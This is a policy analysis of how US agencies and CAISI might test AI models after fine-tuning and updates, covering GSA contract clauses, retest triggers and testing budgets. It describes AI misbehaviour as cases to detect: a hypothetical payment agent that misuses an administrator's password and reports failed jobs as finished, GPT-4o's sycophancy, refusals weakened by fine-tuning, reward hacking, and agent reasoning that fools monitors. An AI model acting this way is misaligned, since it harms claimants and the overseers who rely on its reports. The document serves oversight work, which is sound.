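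CAISI supplies methods under this agreement, and agencies would do much of the testing. The announcement doesn't mention fine-tuned versions or comparisons with the original model. GSA did not respond when FedScoop asked what the agency's evaluations involved at the time and whether it would publish them (*GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*).

Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, already requires civilian agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it. The term covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, so a model that drafts benefits decisions would very likely qualify. A companion memorandum, M-25-22, addresses buying AI, including contract terms for testing and monitoring it. Because M-25-21 applies to how an agency uses AI, the duty to test should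 extend to a fine-tuned version no matter who trained it. M-25-21 does not cover national-security systems, so it does not apply to Claude Gov in its intended setting.

For military versions, the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 provides for a Defense Department team to assess AI models and develop a common framework for doing so. Its members could presumably get the clearances needed to test versions trained on classified data. But the provision covers only the department's own oversight, so a contract would still have to require the supplier to cooperate.

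### A tested model trained on benefits cases

Suppose CAISI has tested a commercial model, and a benefits agency then fine-tunes it on 50,000 closed case files. The new version will draft eligibility decisions and look up claims in a database. The agency doesn't need to repeat every test CAISI ran.

| Result for the commercial model | What the agency should do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| High score for cyber or weapons capability | Carry it over | Case files are unlikely to remove these skills |
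| Low score for the same capabilities | Run a short comparison | Weaker refusals may expose skills that the first test missed |
| Refusal of malicious requests | Run a short comparison | Harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals by varying amounts |
| Harmless answers to general questions | Run a short comparison, partly in case-file format | Misalignment may appear only in prompts that resemble the training data |
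| Resistance to hidden instructions | Redo the test | The agency's forms, tools and permissions are new |
| Conduct when a task fails | Redo the test | It depends on the agent's instructions and permissions |
| Accuracy on eligibility rules | Test from scratch | The commercial test did not measure it |
| Leaks of claimants' details | Test from scratch | The original model had not seen the case files |

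In a short comparison, the agency gives the same requests to both versions and looks for a difference. A standard formula estimates how many requests each version needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the share of malicious requests that the original answers, and p₂ is the new version's share. The constants give 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting a real change. If the original answers 8% of requests, as American models did under a common jailbreak in CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation, about 165 requests are enough to detect a rise of 10.3 points, the largest that Paramkusham saw after ordinary fine-tuning. Detecting the average rise he found, 3.3 points, takes about 1,250 requests. Fewer may be enough if the two versions usually respond the same way, because each request serves as its own control.

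A test with a few hundred requests would therefore detect a serious loss of refusals but probably miss a typical one. This seems acceptable for a tool that only trained staff can use, as long as the agency runs the full safeguard test if it finds a clear change. The agency also needs the original version for comparison, so its contract should stop the supplier from withdrawing it before the test is finished.

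### Classified data and deliberate reductions in refusals

A model trained on classified information is harder to test because it may contain that information. According to myportal.gr's *Πεντάγωνο*, Aalok Mehta, director of the Wadhwani AI Center, warned that such a model could reveal an agent's name to military users without the necessary clearance. Testers would therefore need clearances and secure equipment even to ask it harmless questions.

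Much of the test can still be unclassified. CAISI could write the requests and the scoring program, and cleared staff could run them on both versions and report only the change in each score. The Pentagon's plan also begins with a trial of the models' performance on unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images. Testers could use the same trial to check whether the training method weakens refusals. They couldn't rule out a different effect from the secret data, but they would catch a bad method early.

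The agency may also have paid for a model that refuses less. In a simple comparison of refusal rates, Claude Gov's readiness to discuss classified documents would count as a fault. The agency should list in advance the requests the new version should answer, and score them separately from those it should still refuse. Testers can't check a model against a goal of "minimal refusal rates", because that goal doesn't identify any request the model should refuse.

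Removing refusals alone doesn't seem to make a model malicious. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o without safety training, and it gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, in a few narrow areas such as advice to vulnerable users. But when they used reinforcement learning to reward versions of o3-mini for bad advice, those without safety training became substantially more misaligned than those with it. An agency that asks for fewer refusals and then applies reinforcement learning should test the model more carefully after that training.

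### Responsibility when the agency does the training

If the developer fine-tunes the model, the contract can require it to hand over the finished version for testing. If the agency fine-tunes the model, the developer can fairly say that it never saw the training files and shouldn't answer for their effect. The agency will probably reply that the original model was too fragile because it lost its refusals after harmless training. Comparing the two versions can show that the fine-tuned one is worse, but it can't settle how much each party is to blame.

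A workable division would make the supplier responsible for the original model and for accurate instructions on fine-tuning it, and the agency responsible for its data and for testing the fine-tuned version. Someone outside the office that commissioned the tool should run that test, because the office will want to start using the tool. The supplier would still have to help, for instance by sharing the original model's test results. It would also have to give testers the access they need, since an agency that fine-tunes through a developer's online service may never have the weights.

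The Pentagon's May 2026 deals for classified networks included Nvidia and Reflection, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026). Both companies make open models, which an agency can download and fine-tune without signing a contract with the developer. A testing condition in a supply contract would not apply in that case, so only a rule addressed to the agency, such as M-25-21, would require a test.

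## Retesting after updates: the GSA clause and the American AI Security Act

A developer can change how a model behaves without releasing a new one. OpenAI did this by accident in April 2025 with GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. An update rolled out on 24 and 25 April made the model flatter users and, by OpenAI's account, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April and finished about a day later.

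OpenAI explained the cause in a post-mortem on 2 May. The update combined several changes that had each looked helpful. One of them used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as an extra reward in training. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The automated tests had gone well, and users in a small trial had liked the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and released the update anyway.

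In July 2025 the X account that uses xAI's Grok model to answer people posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI apologised on 12 July and blamed an update, live for 16 hours, to code "upstream" of the bot. Old instructions in that code told Grok not to be afraid of offending people and to reflect the tone of the posts it was answering, including extremist ones. xAI said the fault was independent of the underlying language model. Two days after the apology, the Defense Department announced its contract with xAI.

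A single test before purchase would have missed both faults, because neither existed yet. Retesting Grok's weights afterwards wouldn't have helped, since xAI had not changed them. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's weights but kept the name, so a customer checking the product name would not have noticed the update. At a benefits agency, an assistant with GPT-4o's fault might agree with any caseworker who already wanted to refuse a claim.

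### When the GSA clause applies

GSA's clause 552.239-7001, issued on 28 September 2026, is the closest federal procurement has publicly come to a general rule on updates. It is a class deviation, a departure from GSA's own acquisition regulation that works as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that it applies to GSA solicitations issued from 19 October. Contracting officers may add it to older contracts but don't have to, so an agency that bought its coding agent in the summer may have no right to the notices described below.

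Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) sets out two conditions for the clause to apply. The government must be buying a system in which a language model is a "material feature", and government data must go directly into the model or come out of it. A coding agent that reads the agency's payment records clearly meets both.

The answer may be different if the agency hires a contractor to maintain the payment software and the contractor uses its own coding agent. The clause generally exempts a contractor's internal tools when the government neither receives nor uses them. An update could then make the agent more careless with the agency's software, and the clause would not require the contractor to disclose it, although other contract terms might.

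GSA's March draft of the clause covered every kind of AI system, but the June draft covered only language models, according to Holland & Knight's *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules For LLM Contractors* (2026). The June version still applied whenever a language model would process government data, so it could have covered the contractor's internal agent.

### Notice before and after a change

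According to Legal 500, a supplier must give 30 calendar days' written notice before a "Material Change", such as adding or replacing a language model. That should be long enough for an agency to run a moderate test before the new model arrives, provided the supplier gives the agency early access to it.

The 30-day rule was narrower in GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It covered new or changed service providers and planned changes in what the contractor had disclosed, namely which AI systems it used and whether anyone had configured them to comply with foreign or commercial rules. The June draft required 30 days' notice of planned material changes, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026) notes that this draft was the first to define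 "Material Change" and that GSA renamed the section from "change management" to "Change Notification". The new name is more accurate because the section is mostly about telling the government about changes.

According to Will, a separate rule requires the supplier to report within seven calendar days a "material change that materially increases" biased output, weakens safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, or makes answers less accurate or truthful. The March draft applied this rule to "any AI service change" with such an effect. The final wording seems to require both the change and its effect to be material. A supplier could argue that editing one line in a system prompt is not a material change, even if the agent behaves much worse afterwards.

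In the March draft, the seven days for giving notice began when the contractor identified the change. If the final clause works the same way, a supplier that rarely tests its product will rarely owe a notice. The March draft also required the notice to include the purpose of the change and "the evaluation approach used", among other things. Knowing how the supplier had checked its own work would have helped the agency decide whether to run a test itself.

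A supplier has 72 hours to report a security incident that may affect government data, but seven days to report weakened guardrails. The difference is hard to justify for an agent that can act on its own, because weaker guardrails could let it cause an incident within those seven days.

The clause would have given an agency very little warning of the 2025 updates. OpenAI might have owed 30 days' notice for GPT-4o if new weights under an old name count as replacing a model, but it could have described the update as routine. Grok's faulty code was neither a new model nor a replacement for one. Both companies could have met the seven-day rule's deadline after the fault was over.

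### Emergencies, retired models and suppliers that don't control the model

The March draft had no exception for emergencies. The final clause has a separate rule for emergency changes, which Legal 500 mentions without giving its terms. Some exception was necessary, since a supplier that discovers an attack can't give 30 days' notice before fixing it.

When an outside provider retires a model, the supplier must tell the agency within five business days after the provider's announcement and make best efforts to provide access to the successor. The March draft was more specific and called for "reasonable effort" to let the government use the old and new models side by side for at least 30 days with a major version and 15 with a minor one. PilieroMazza (2026) found the same periods in the June draft. An overlap like this lets testers run a short comparison with the older version.

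Many suppliers build on a model that another company controls. They are still responsible under the clause, but they can only pass on what that company tells them. Suppliers must extend the clause's duties to subcontractors that handle government data. If a cloud company hosts the model, the developer who trained it may never handle that data, and so may have no duty to explain what an update changed. The host would know when it installed the new weights but might not know how they behave.

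### A right to test without a duty to retest

The government has the right to run automated assessments of "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content", and other factors it chooses. The March draft also included this right and let the government test the system "as deployed and configured for government users" at any time, which would have covered the system prompt and filters. The final clause refers to assessments "of the LLM", which sounds narrower, but its title uses "LLMs" as short for whole language-model systems, so it probably still covers the system prompt and filters.

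The March draft also required suppliers to provide the tools for running the government's benchmarks on the live system, and let the government keep the benchmarks secret. Secrecy matters more when the agency repeats a test after each update than when it runs the test only once.

A right to automated assessments would cover a program that gives the payment agent 200 jobs and checks each log for the administrator's password, but it may not let the government send in a team of people to spend a week looking for a way around the safeguards. The clause also requires a summary of any intermediate steps that the system records, which would give testers some record of the agent's actions. MeriTalk points out that this requirement doesn't extend to an explanation of the model's internal reasoning.

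GSA expanded the government's right to suspend a model. The drafts let the government suspend use until the supplier had satisfactorily addressed "performance issues". The final clause lets it suspend use "at any time", with no stated reason and no stated way for the supplier to get the suspension lifted.

These provisions do not require a test after a supplier gives notice. When a supplier announces a replacement model, the contracting officer can order an assessment, ask the supplier questions or file the notice without acting on it. The supplier has complied in each case. An agency using the model for high-impact decisions may have to test it under the White House memorandum M-25-21, but the GSA clause does not add a duty to test.

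An agency could add a retesting requirement to its own order. The March draft expressly let the two sides supplement or revise the rules on changes for a single order, though it didn't extend this to the paragraph on government assessments. A short requirement would be enough, for example that the agency test the new version within 20 days of any notice of a change or reduce the agent's permissions until it does.

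### The American AI Security Act

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, the bill would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before their first release, and again before deploying them after "substantial modifications". The GSA clause has no mandatory retest. The bill would also apply to developers that sell nothing to the government.

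The NSA would have 30 days for each review and could extend it by another 30. Developers would give the agency information about training, their own safety tests and their plans for deployment. They would generally have to implement the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model, whereas sharing models early under the June executive order is voluntary. The bill was in committee when MeriTalk reported on it.

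The bill has a firm rule on when to retest, but the reviews would cover only capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. GPT-4o's flattery and Grok's praise of Hitler would fall outside them. An update that made the payment agent more willing to borrow passwords would also pass, as long as it didn't make the agent a much better hacker.

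Much would depend on how the Commerce Department defines "substantial", which it would presumably have to do in its regulations. Another House proposal, the Great American AI Act, apparently has more than one threshold. A summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan lists "material modification" and "substantial modification" as separate defined terms.

OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year. If each had counted as substantial, the reviews would have taken 150 days in total, or 300 with every extension. Commerce would probably exclude such updates because they weren't meant to make the model better at hacking. But a developer can't always predict the side effects of training, so someone would have to run at least a brief capability test to know that an update was safe to exclude.

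If the NSA misses its deadline, the developer may deploy the model anyway. This protects developers from a slow or understaffed agency, and Congress would probably not pass the bill without something like it. But more updates will go out unreviewed when the NSA is busiest. A buyer can't tell whether an updated model was released because the NSA found no problem or because it ran out of time. A federal contract could require the supplier to disclose which, if secrecy rules allowed it.

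### Four triggers for a retest

The drafter of a retesting requirement has to decide what triggers it. The trigger could be every change to the model, a listed type of change, a measured shift in the model's results on a short standing test, or a set date.

Suppose the agency's payment agent goes through 50 changes in a year, and a full retest takes ten working days. Five of the changes matter:

- In February the supplier edits the system prompt to make the agent more persistent when a job fails. The agent starts using the administrator's password in 5% of its jobs instead of 1%.
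- In April the developer trains the model further on users' ratings and keeps its name. The agent now reports some failed jobs as finished.
- In June the supplier urgently patches a filter against a new hijacking attack.
- In August the agency itself gives the agent access to a second database.
- In October a successor replaces the model. It is no worse at the payment work but is far better at hacking.

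The other 45 are small edits that make no noticeable difference.

| Change | Every change | Listed types (new weights, tools or permissions) | Weekly standing test | Every January and July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February prompt | Retest | Missed | Retest, probably within two weeks | Found in July |
| April training | Retest | Retest | Retest, if the test checks the agent's reports | Found in July |
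| June patch | Retest, while the patch waits | No retest | No retest | Tested in July |
| August database | Retest | Retest | Missed until someone adds the database to the test | Tested in January |
| October successor | Retest | Retest | Probably missed | Tested in January |
| 45 small edits | 45 retests | No retest | No retest, barring a rare false alarm | No separate retest |
| Full retests in the year | 50 | 3 | 1 or 2 | 2 |

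Retesting after every change would take 500 working days, about twice as many as there are in a year, so the agency would need two permanent teams for one product. Nine-tenths of their work would go into testing edits that made no difference. Suppliers would also start releasing changes in large batches, which would make it harder to find out which change caused a fault.

A list is much cheaper and easy to enforce, because both sides can see whether the weights have changed. But it would miss the February prompt and would have missed Grok's faulty code, because neither kind of change is on the list. The drafter could add system prompts, but then most of the small edits would also need a retest. The Association for Competitive Technology, a trade group, wanted GSA to replace its fixed "material change" wording with a standard based on risk (Association for Competitive Technology (2026)). Such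 a standard might catch the February edit, but only if someone recognised in advance that asking an agent to be persistent was risky.

With a standing test nobody has to predict which changes are dangerous. Each week a program gives the agent 200 simulated jobs that fail for lack of access, and counts how often it uses the password. At the usual rate of 1%, testers expect two misuses, and they could order a full retest if they see seven or more. The chance of reaching seven is

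P = 1 − Σ C(200, k) pᵏ (1 − p)²⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 0 to 6

where p is the agent's true rate of misuse and C(200, k) is the number of ways to choose k jobs out of 200. At 1% the result is about 0.4% a week, or one false alarm every four or five years. At 5% it is 88%, so the first test after the February edit would very likely catch it. If the edit had only doubled the rate to 2%, each test would have an 11% chance of noticing, although 12 weekly tests together would have about a 75% chance. These figures assume that the jobs are varied enough to count as independent.

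A standing test finds only what its designers thought to measure. OpenAI's automated tests missed GPT-4o's flattery because none of them looked for it. Payment jobs likewise wouldn't show that the October successor had become dangerous at hacking. Testers would also have to keep changing the weekly jobs, as with any fixed test.

The main advantage of testing on a fixed calendar is that nobody has to agree on what changed. It also catches slow drift and unreported changes. But it can leave a serious fault in place for months. An agent that handles 10,000 jobs a year would do about 3,750 between the middle of February and the July test. It would borrow the password in nearly 190 of them, compared with about 40 if the supplier had not edited the prompt. If the first weekly test caught the edit, the agent would have borrowed the password in only about ten jobs.

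Scheduled tests can easily miss short faults. A weekly test on a random day would have had a 57% chance of falling within GPT-4o's four bad days, compared with about 2% for a test every six months. The weekly test would have had a less than 10% chance of falling within Grok's 16 hours. The agency would learn of a fault like Grok's sooner from its own staff, if it gave them an easy way to report odd answers and someone read the reports.

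The list and the standing test cover most of each other's gaps. A list of new weights, tools and permissions would trigger a retest for the October successor, and a weekly test would catch the February prompt. Scheduled retesting could be limited to one full test a year to check for unreported changes. GSA's clause already provides for notice of some listed changes and permits automated tests, so an agency could build this combination on it. The agency would have to take on part of the duty, because it made the August change itself.

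### Urgent patches

The strongest objection to retesting is that it could delay security fixes. When someone finds a way to hijack an agent, customers are exposed until the supplier installs the fix. If the supplier first has to give 30 days' notice and then wait ten working days for a test, attackers have about six weeks to exploit a known flaw. More people could also learn of the flaw from the notice.

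An agency could let the supplier install an urgent patch immediately and retest afterwards. The GSA clause presumably allows installation before retesting through its emergency rule. But suppliers would be tempted to call inconvenient updates urgent, or to add other changes to a genuine patch. A contract could limit the exception to changes that only fix an identified vulnerability, and let it lapse unless the agency has tested the patched version within, say, 20 days. The supplier could send details of the vulnerability to a security officer and keep them out of the ordinary contract file.

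A supplier may also argue that most urgent patches need no retest, because they alter a filter or ordinary software and leave the weights alone. This is often true, but Grok's fault also came from code outside the model. A new filter could block a harmless command that the payment agent needs, causing more jobs to fail and giving the agent more occasions to look for the password. The standing test is a good compromise, because if it takes only an hour or two, the supplier can run it before installing the patch, or the agency can run it the same evening.

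Sometimes the supplier can go back to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. If the agency has already tested that version, it shouldn't have to test it again, and the contract could require the supplier to keep the last tested version available. Going back works well when an update has made behaviour worse, but it doesn't help with a newly discovered security hole, which the older version probably has too.

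While it waits, the agency can also limit what the agent can do. Full suspension under the GSA clause would stop an attack through the agent, but staff would have to maintain the payment software by hand, and claimants might get their money late. For a few days, the agency could instead let the agent only read the code and suggest changes, and have a person make them.

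## What each scope would demand of CAISI's staff and budget

CAISI would likely run the retests that agencies are waiting for, but it is a very small office for the job. It gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*.

### CAISI in late 2026

CAISI has no permanent director. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, then replaced him during onboarding (Mitchell, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026). His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). Arvind Raman, who had been director of NIST only since May, took over as acting head (MeriTalk, *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*).

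The vacancy would matter more if contracts carried a testing condition. Someone would have to decide whose model CAISI tested first when two suppliers planned launches for the same week, and defend any result that led a company to lose a contract. An acting director who also has to run NIST has little time for either.

CAISI's independence is also in doubt. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, though CAISI still formally reports to NIST's director. Critics fear that officials could soften its findings to please the industry, while others think closer ties to the president might bring the center more money. The two former officials did not describe any findings being altered. But once test results decide who can sell to the government, a White House in a dispute with a supplier has a stake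 in that supplier's results.

Outsiders can't easily check, because CAISI has stopped publishing its assessments. Congress began asking why in August.

NIST's *Careers at CAISI* lists six teams: agent security, applied systems, chemistry and biology, cyber, frontier assessment, and partnerships. It calls them small but gives no headcount, and none was hiring at the end of September. NIST's AI work as a whole had 93 posts in 2026, and CAISI accounts for about a fifth of the funding behind them. If its share of the posts matched its share of the funding, CAISI would have about 18, but this is a crude guess because it also works with outside collaborators.

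Hiring would be slow even with more money. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in July that the people CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He suggested recruiting them for "tours of duty". CAISI also requires US citizenship and mostly in-person work in Washington or San Francisco.

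### The 2027 budget request

In NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, the administration asks Congress to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $27 million and add 34 posts, including five evaluation scientists and two specialists in offensive cyber work. (NIST's base figure of $11 million is above the $10 million usually quoted.) About $11 million of the increase would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign systems, and $5 million for researching and publishing evaluations. Only about a third of the new money would go to salaries and benefits, and much of the rest would go to contracts, equipment and utilities.

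NIST expected to publish four test reports in 2027 without the increase and eight with it, rising to twelve by 2029. It set these targets in April, before the reported order to stop publishing. Because the targets count only published reports, any tests CAISI runs without publishing the results would not count toward them.

Congress did not approve this fiscal year's budget before the year began on 1 October. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reports that a House version gave NIST's laboratories $725.4 million, slightly less than the administration had requested, but it gives no figure for CAISI. The Senate's draft spending bill for Commerce, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026), was still a committee print on 12 November. The House had passed a stopgap in July to continue 2026 activities (Amendment, *HR9770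 U.S. House*), so CAISI is probably still funded at last year's level.

### The House bill to put CAISI into law

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced on 18 June 2026, would give CAISI a basis in law. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously a week later. The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032 and rename the center again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Authorising money only permits Congress to spend it, so the center would still depend on the yearly spending bills.

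Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it, conceding that nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's cap on the number of technical experts the center could hire. That cap could matter as much as the money, because even with more funding, CAISI would need people to design more tests.

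The bill would define the center's scope loosely. Its stated purpose, continued American leadership in the "research, development, and evaluation" of AI, allows propensity tests but doesn't require them. Testing would be voluntary for companies, and the center could not regulate them, according to Modern Action, a site that summarises legislation. In committee, members added interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model) and a duty to assess trends in AI systems that do AI research on their own, according to the House Science Committee. Both additions would give CAISI more work without more funding, though interpretability research could improve the internal probes that help testers detect evaluation awareness.

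The protection would also be temporary, because the section that creates the center would expire five years after enactment, according to PRIA, another site that summarises bills. Until then, a future commerce secretary would still have a good deal of say. Kratsios told Congress in January that a permanent CAISI should focus on standards (MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*), and by July he was asking for resources to test models.

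By mid-September, neither this bill nor the ten others in its package had reached the House floor. Obernolte said they could be combined into one bill eligible for a vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

### An illustrative workload

Suppose six federal contractors each release four frontier models a year. Testing each release once would take CAISI 24 tests. If agencies also use five fine-tuned versions of each release, CAISI would have six versions of each to test, for a total of 144 tests. If it also retests every version three times a year after updates, each version would need four tests, for a total of 576.

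These are round numbers chosen for illustration, as is the assumption that CAISI spends its whole budget on testing.

| Yearly budget | Releases only (24 tests) | With agency versions (144 tests) | With three retests each (576 tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million (2026) | $417,000 a test | $69,000 | $17,000 |
| $20 million (House bill) | $833,000 | $139,000 | $35,000 |
| $27 million (2027 request) | $1,125,000 | $188,000 | $47,000 |
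| $100 million (Obernolte's estimate) | $4,167,000 | $694,000 | $174,000 |

Each evaluation scientist in the budget request would cost roughly $200,000 to $230,000 a year with benefits. At today's budget, $417,000 would pay for about two of them for a year, $69,000 for one for about four months, and $17,000 for one for a month, with nothing left for computing. CAISI would have to finish more than two tests every working day to complete 576 in a year.

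The true figures are lower than those in the table, because CAISI can't spend its whole budget on testing contractors' models. It has seventeen tasks under the AI Action Plan, including research on foreign competition. If CAISI spent half its budget on this testing, every figure in the table would halve.

Four releases a year is probably an underestimate for the busiest developers. AISI's October comparison included five recent models from Anthropic. Six contractors is a reasonable guess, since five large developers have agreements with CAISI and the Pentagon signed eight companies for its classified networks. But some of those eight sell chips or cloud services as well as models, and a condition that covered every firm reselling a model would apply to far more than six.

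Judging by its record, CAISI could probably manage 24 tests a year. It had done at least 40 evaluations by May 2026, 21 months after its first agreements with developers. That is about two a month, though some may have been quick checks. Still, testing each contractor's new release for cyber, chemical and biological capabilities looks like roughly the job CAISI already does.

Few testing costs have been published, and a cost estimate means little unless it specifies how thorough the test is. Dividing NIST's $11 million base by the four reports it expected to publish in 2027 gives $2.75 million a report, but that is an upper limit because the center produces more than reports. The Government Accountability Office's investigators needed under 12 hours per chatbot to get past its safeguards. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack took three experts six days at OpenAI to study one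 incident.

### The extra cost of propensity tests

Once CAISI has built a set of hacking tasks that a program can score, testing another model mostly takes computing time, plus some expert effort to push the model as hard as an attacker would. (Chemistry and biology are slower, because there is no program that can check whether a novice could really have made the weapon.)

Propensity tests need a few hundred varied runs even to find common failures. The median run in AISI's December cyber test cost $168, and at that price 300 runs would cost about $50,000.

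Someone has to read each run step by step, because a mistake may not show in the final result. If a reader needs half an hour per run and works 1,800 hours a year, that reader can review 3,600 runs a year.

| | 24 tests | 144 tests | 576 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs at 300 a test | 7,200 | 43,200 | 172,800 |
| Computing at $168 a run | $1.2 million | $7.3 million | $29 million |
| Full-time readers | 2 | 12 | 48 |

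The estimate could be too high for computing, since payment jobs would probably need less than these hacking runs, and too low for reading time, since half an hour is not much time to follow a long job. Even so, CAISI could plausibly find two readers but would struggle to find 12.

Testers should have another language model read every run first and pass only the suspicious ones to human reviewers, which would save a lot of time. But AISI found that an agent's own reasoning can make an attack look acceptable to a monitor, so people would also have to read a random share of the runs the model cleared.

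Realistic settings, by contrast, incur most of their cost before the first run. If two engineers take three months to copy a payment system, with fake claimants and a database that refuses access, their time costs about $100,000. Over 24 releases, that is around $4,000 each, and CAISI could afford several such settings. If five agencies each took a version of every release for one kind of job, five settings would serve all 120 fine-tuned versions. But if every version did a different job, CAISI would need 120 settings, which would cost $12 million. The engineers would also have to keep changing the settings so that developers couldn't train their models to pass.

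Adding propensity tests to a condition is therefore affordable if CAISI runs them on each developer's main release in shared settings, but not if it runs them separately on every agency's version. CAISI can build on the work of its agent security team, which already works on hijacking and on reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without doing the task.

### Short comparisons and sampling

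Most fine-tuned versions don't need a full test. If a short comparison with the original model costs a tenth as much, 24 full tests and 120 short ones cost as much as 36 full tests. That leaves $278,000 for each full test instead of $69,000. Adding the 432 retests as short tests brings the total to the equivalent of about 79 full tests, with $126,000 for each.

The saving is smaller for agents with powerful tools, because how they behave when a job fails needs a fresh test. It makes sense to pay for the longer test on the payment agent and use the short one on the chat assistant.

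CAISI could also test only some of the versions, without telling suppliers which. Suppose 12 of the 120 fine-tuned versions have a serious fault and CAISI picks 24 at random. The sample would have about a 94% chance of including at least one faulty version, but on average CAISI would find only two or three of the 12, and the rest would stay in use. Sampling is therefore a good way to keep suppliers careful, but it does little to reassure a particular agency about the version it uses. It would work better if CAISI always tested the versions that can move money or decide a claim, and sampled the rest.

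### Developer-run tests under government audit

CAISI would cut its costs the most by having developers run the tests, since they already have the computing power, the engineers and access to the model. CAISI could send them secret scenarios, collect complete logs, and then repeat a share of the runs itself.

But a developer could rerun a test the model had failed until it passed, and a small audit might not catch this. If the developer reported 300 clean runs and CAISI repeated 30 without finding a fault, the model could still misbehave in nearly 10% of jobs. Reading the logs would help, provided the developer couldn't delete any. CAISI would also need new scenarios each time, because the old ones would no longer be secret once the developer had them.

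An audit would at least give CAISI a clear job. Anthropic and OpenAI have been promoting outside evaluation firms, and Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn asked the Associated Press what role that leaves for government testing.

### Private evaluators and federal research centres

According to Cybersecurity Dive, the draft that Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan released in June would have CAISI certify private firms as "independent verification organizations" and require each large developer to hire one to audit its safety framework. The firms would send their audits to CAISI. A similar arrangement could work for contracts, though auditing a company's procedures takes different skills from running an agent through 300 failing jobs.

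Gottheimer, whose own bill would assign reviews to the NSA, objects that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government (MeriTalk). He is clearly right about clearances for some work, such as tests involving the NSA's classified benchmark or a model trained on surveillance reports. Clearances matter much less for a benefits agency's payment agent, which testers can monitor without them.

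His point about capacity is harder to answer. Outside testers can do excellent work, as the Hugging Face investigation showed, but there are few of them, and they recruit from the same small pool as CAISI and the developers. Contracts worth several million dollars a year would probably attract more firms, but not by next spring. The objection also applies to CAISI, and Gottheimer was talking about replacing government reviews, so outsiders could still supplement them.

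A bigger problem with private evaluators is that the developer may choose and pay them. It can then look for a lenient evaluator, and the evaluator will want to be hired again. The government could remove much of the incentive to be lenient by assigning the evaluator and having the supplier pay a fixed price whatever the result.

Federally funded research and development centres avoid the problem in another way. Organisations such as MITRE, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute work mainly for government sponsors. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't rely on money from the developers whose models they would test. They also already have secure facilities and technical staff. The Federation of American Scientists proposes using them as assessors for the NSA's cyber review. It concedes that an extra assessor would add time and cost, but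 considers this manageable because the centres already work under Defense Department contracts.

Centres funded by the Defense Department look like the best answer to Gottheimer for military versions and classified data. They are independent of developers, but a centre that depends on the department's money may be reluctant to fail a model the department badly wants, so it would be wise to let CAISI see the results too.

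### Fees

Contractors could pay for the tests. At $417,000 a test, a contractor with four releases would owe about $1.7 million a year, a negligible expense for a large AI company. At the same price, all 576 tests would cost $240 million, or $40 million for each contractor. That would make even the Pentagon's 2025 contracts, worth up to $200 million each, less attractive, and contractors would pass much of the cost back to agencies.

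CAISI would probably need permission from Congress to keep any fees it collected, because federal offices normally have to pass such money to the Treasury. For example, the Senate Appropriations Committee draft for 2027 would let another part of Commerce, the International Trade Administration, keep and spend $12 million in fees, which is more than CAISI's entire budget.

Fees would make the center less dependent on yearly appropriations but more dependent on the companies it tests. Charging every bidder a fixed fee before the test would limit that second dependence. The fee would have to be lower for small suppliers, or only the largest developers could afford to sell to the government.

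### Testing by the buying agency

That leaves the agencies to do the testing. They know what their software has to do and have the records to build realistic tests. Unlike CAISI's staff, a benefits office can tell at a glance that a letter gets the eligibility rule wrong. CAISI is already developing methods for agencies to use under its agreement with the General Services Administration. It could build a payment-system test once and give it to every agency that pays people.

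Many agencies would still need help to run it, and some of the money for that may come from elsewhere. A Senate proposal for the 2027 homeland security budget sets aside at least $5 million for security tests that use AI, partly to help civilian agencies protect the AI they run, according to MeriTalk. That is half of CAISI's yearly budget, and at AISI's price it would pay for the computing for about 100 tests of 300 runs each. But the proposal is written for cybersecurity, so an agency might have to argue that an AI agent borrowing an administrator's password counts as a cybersecurity problem.

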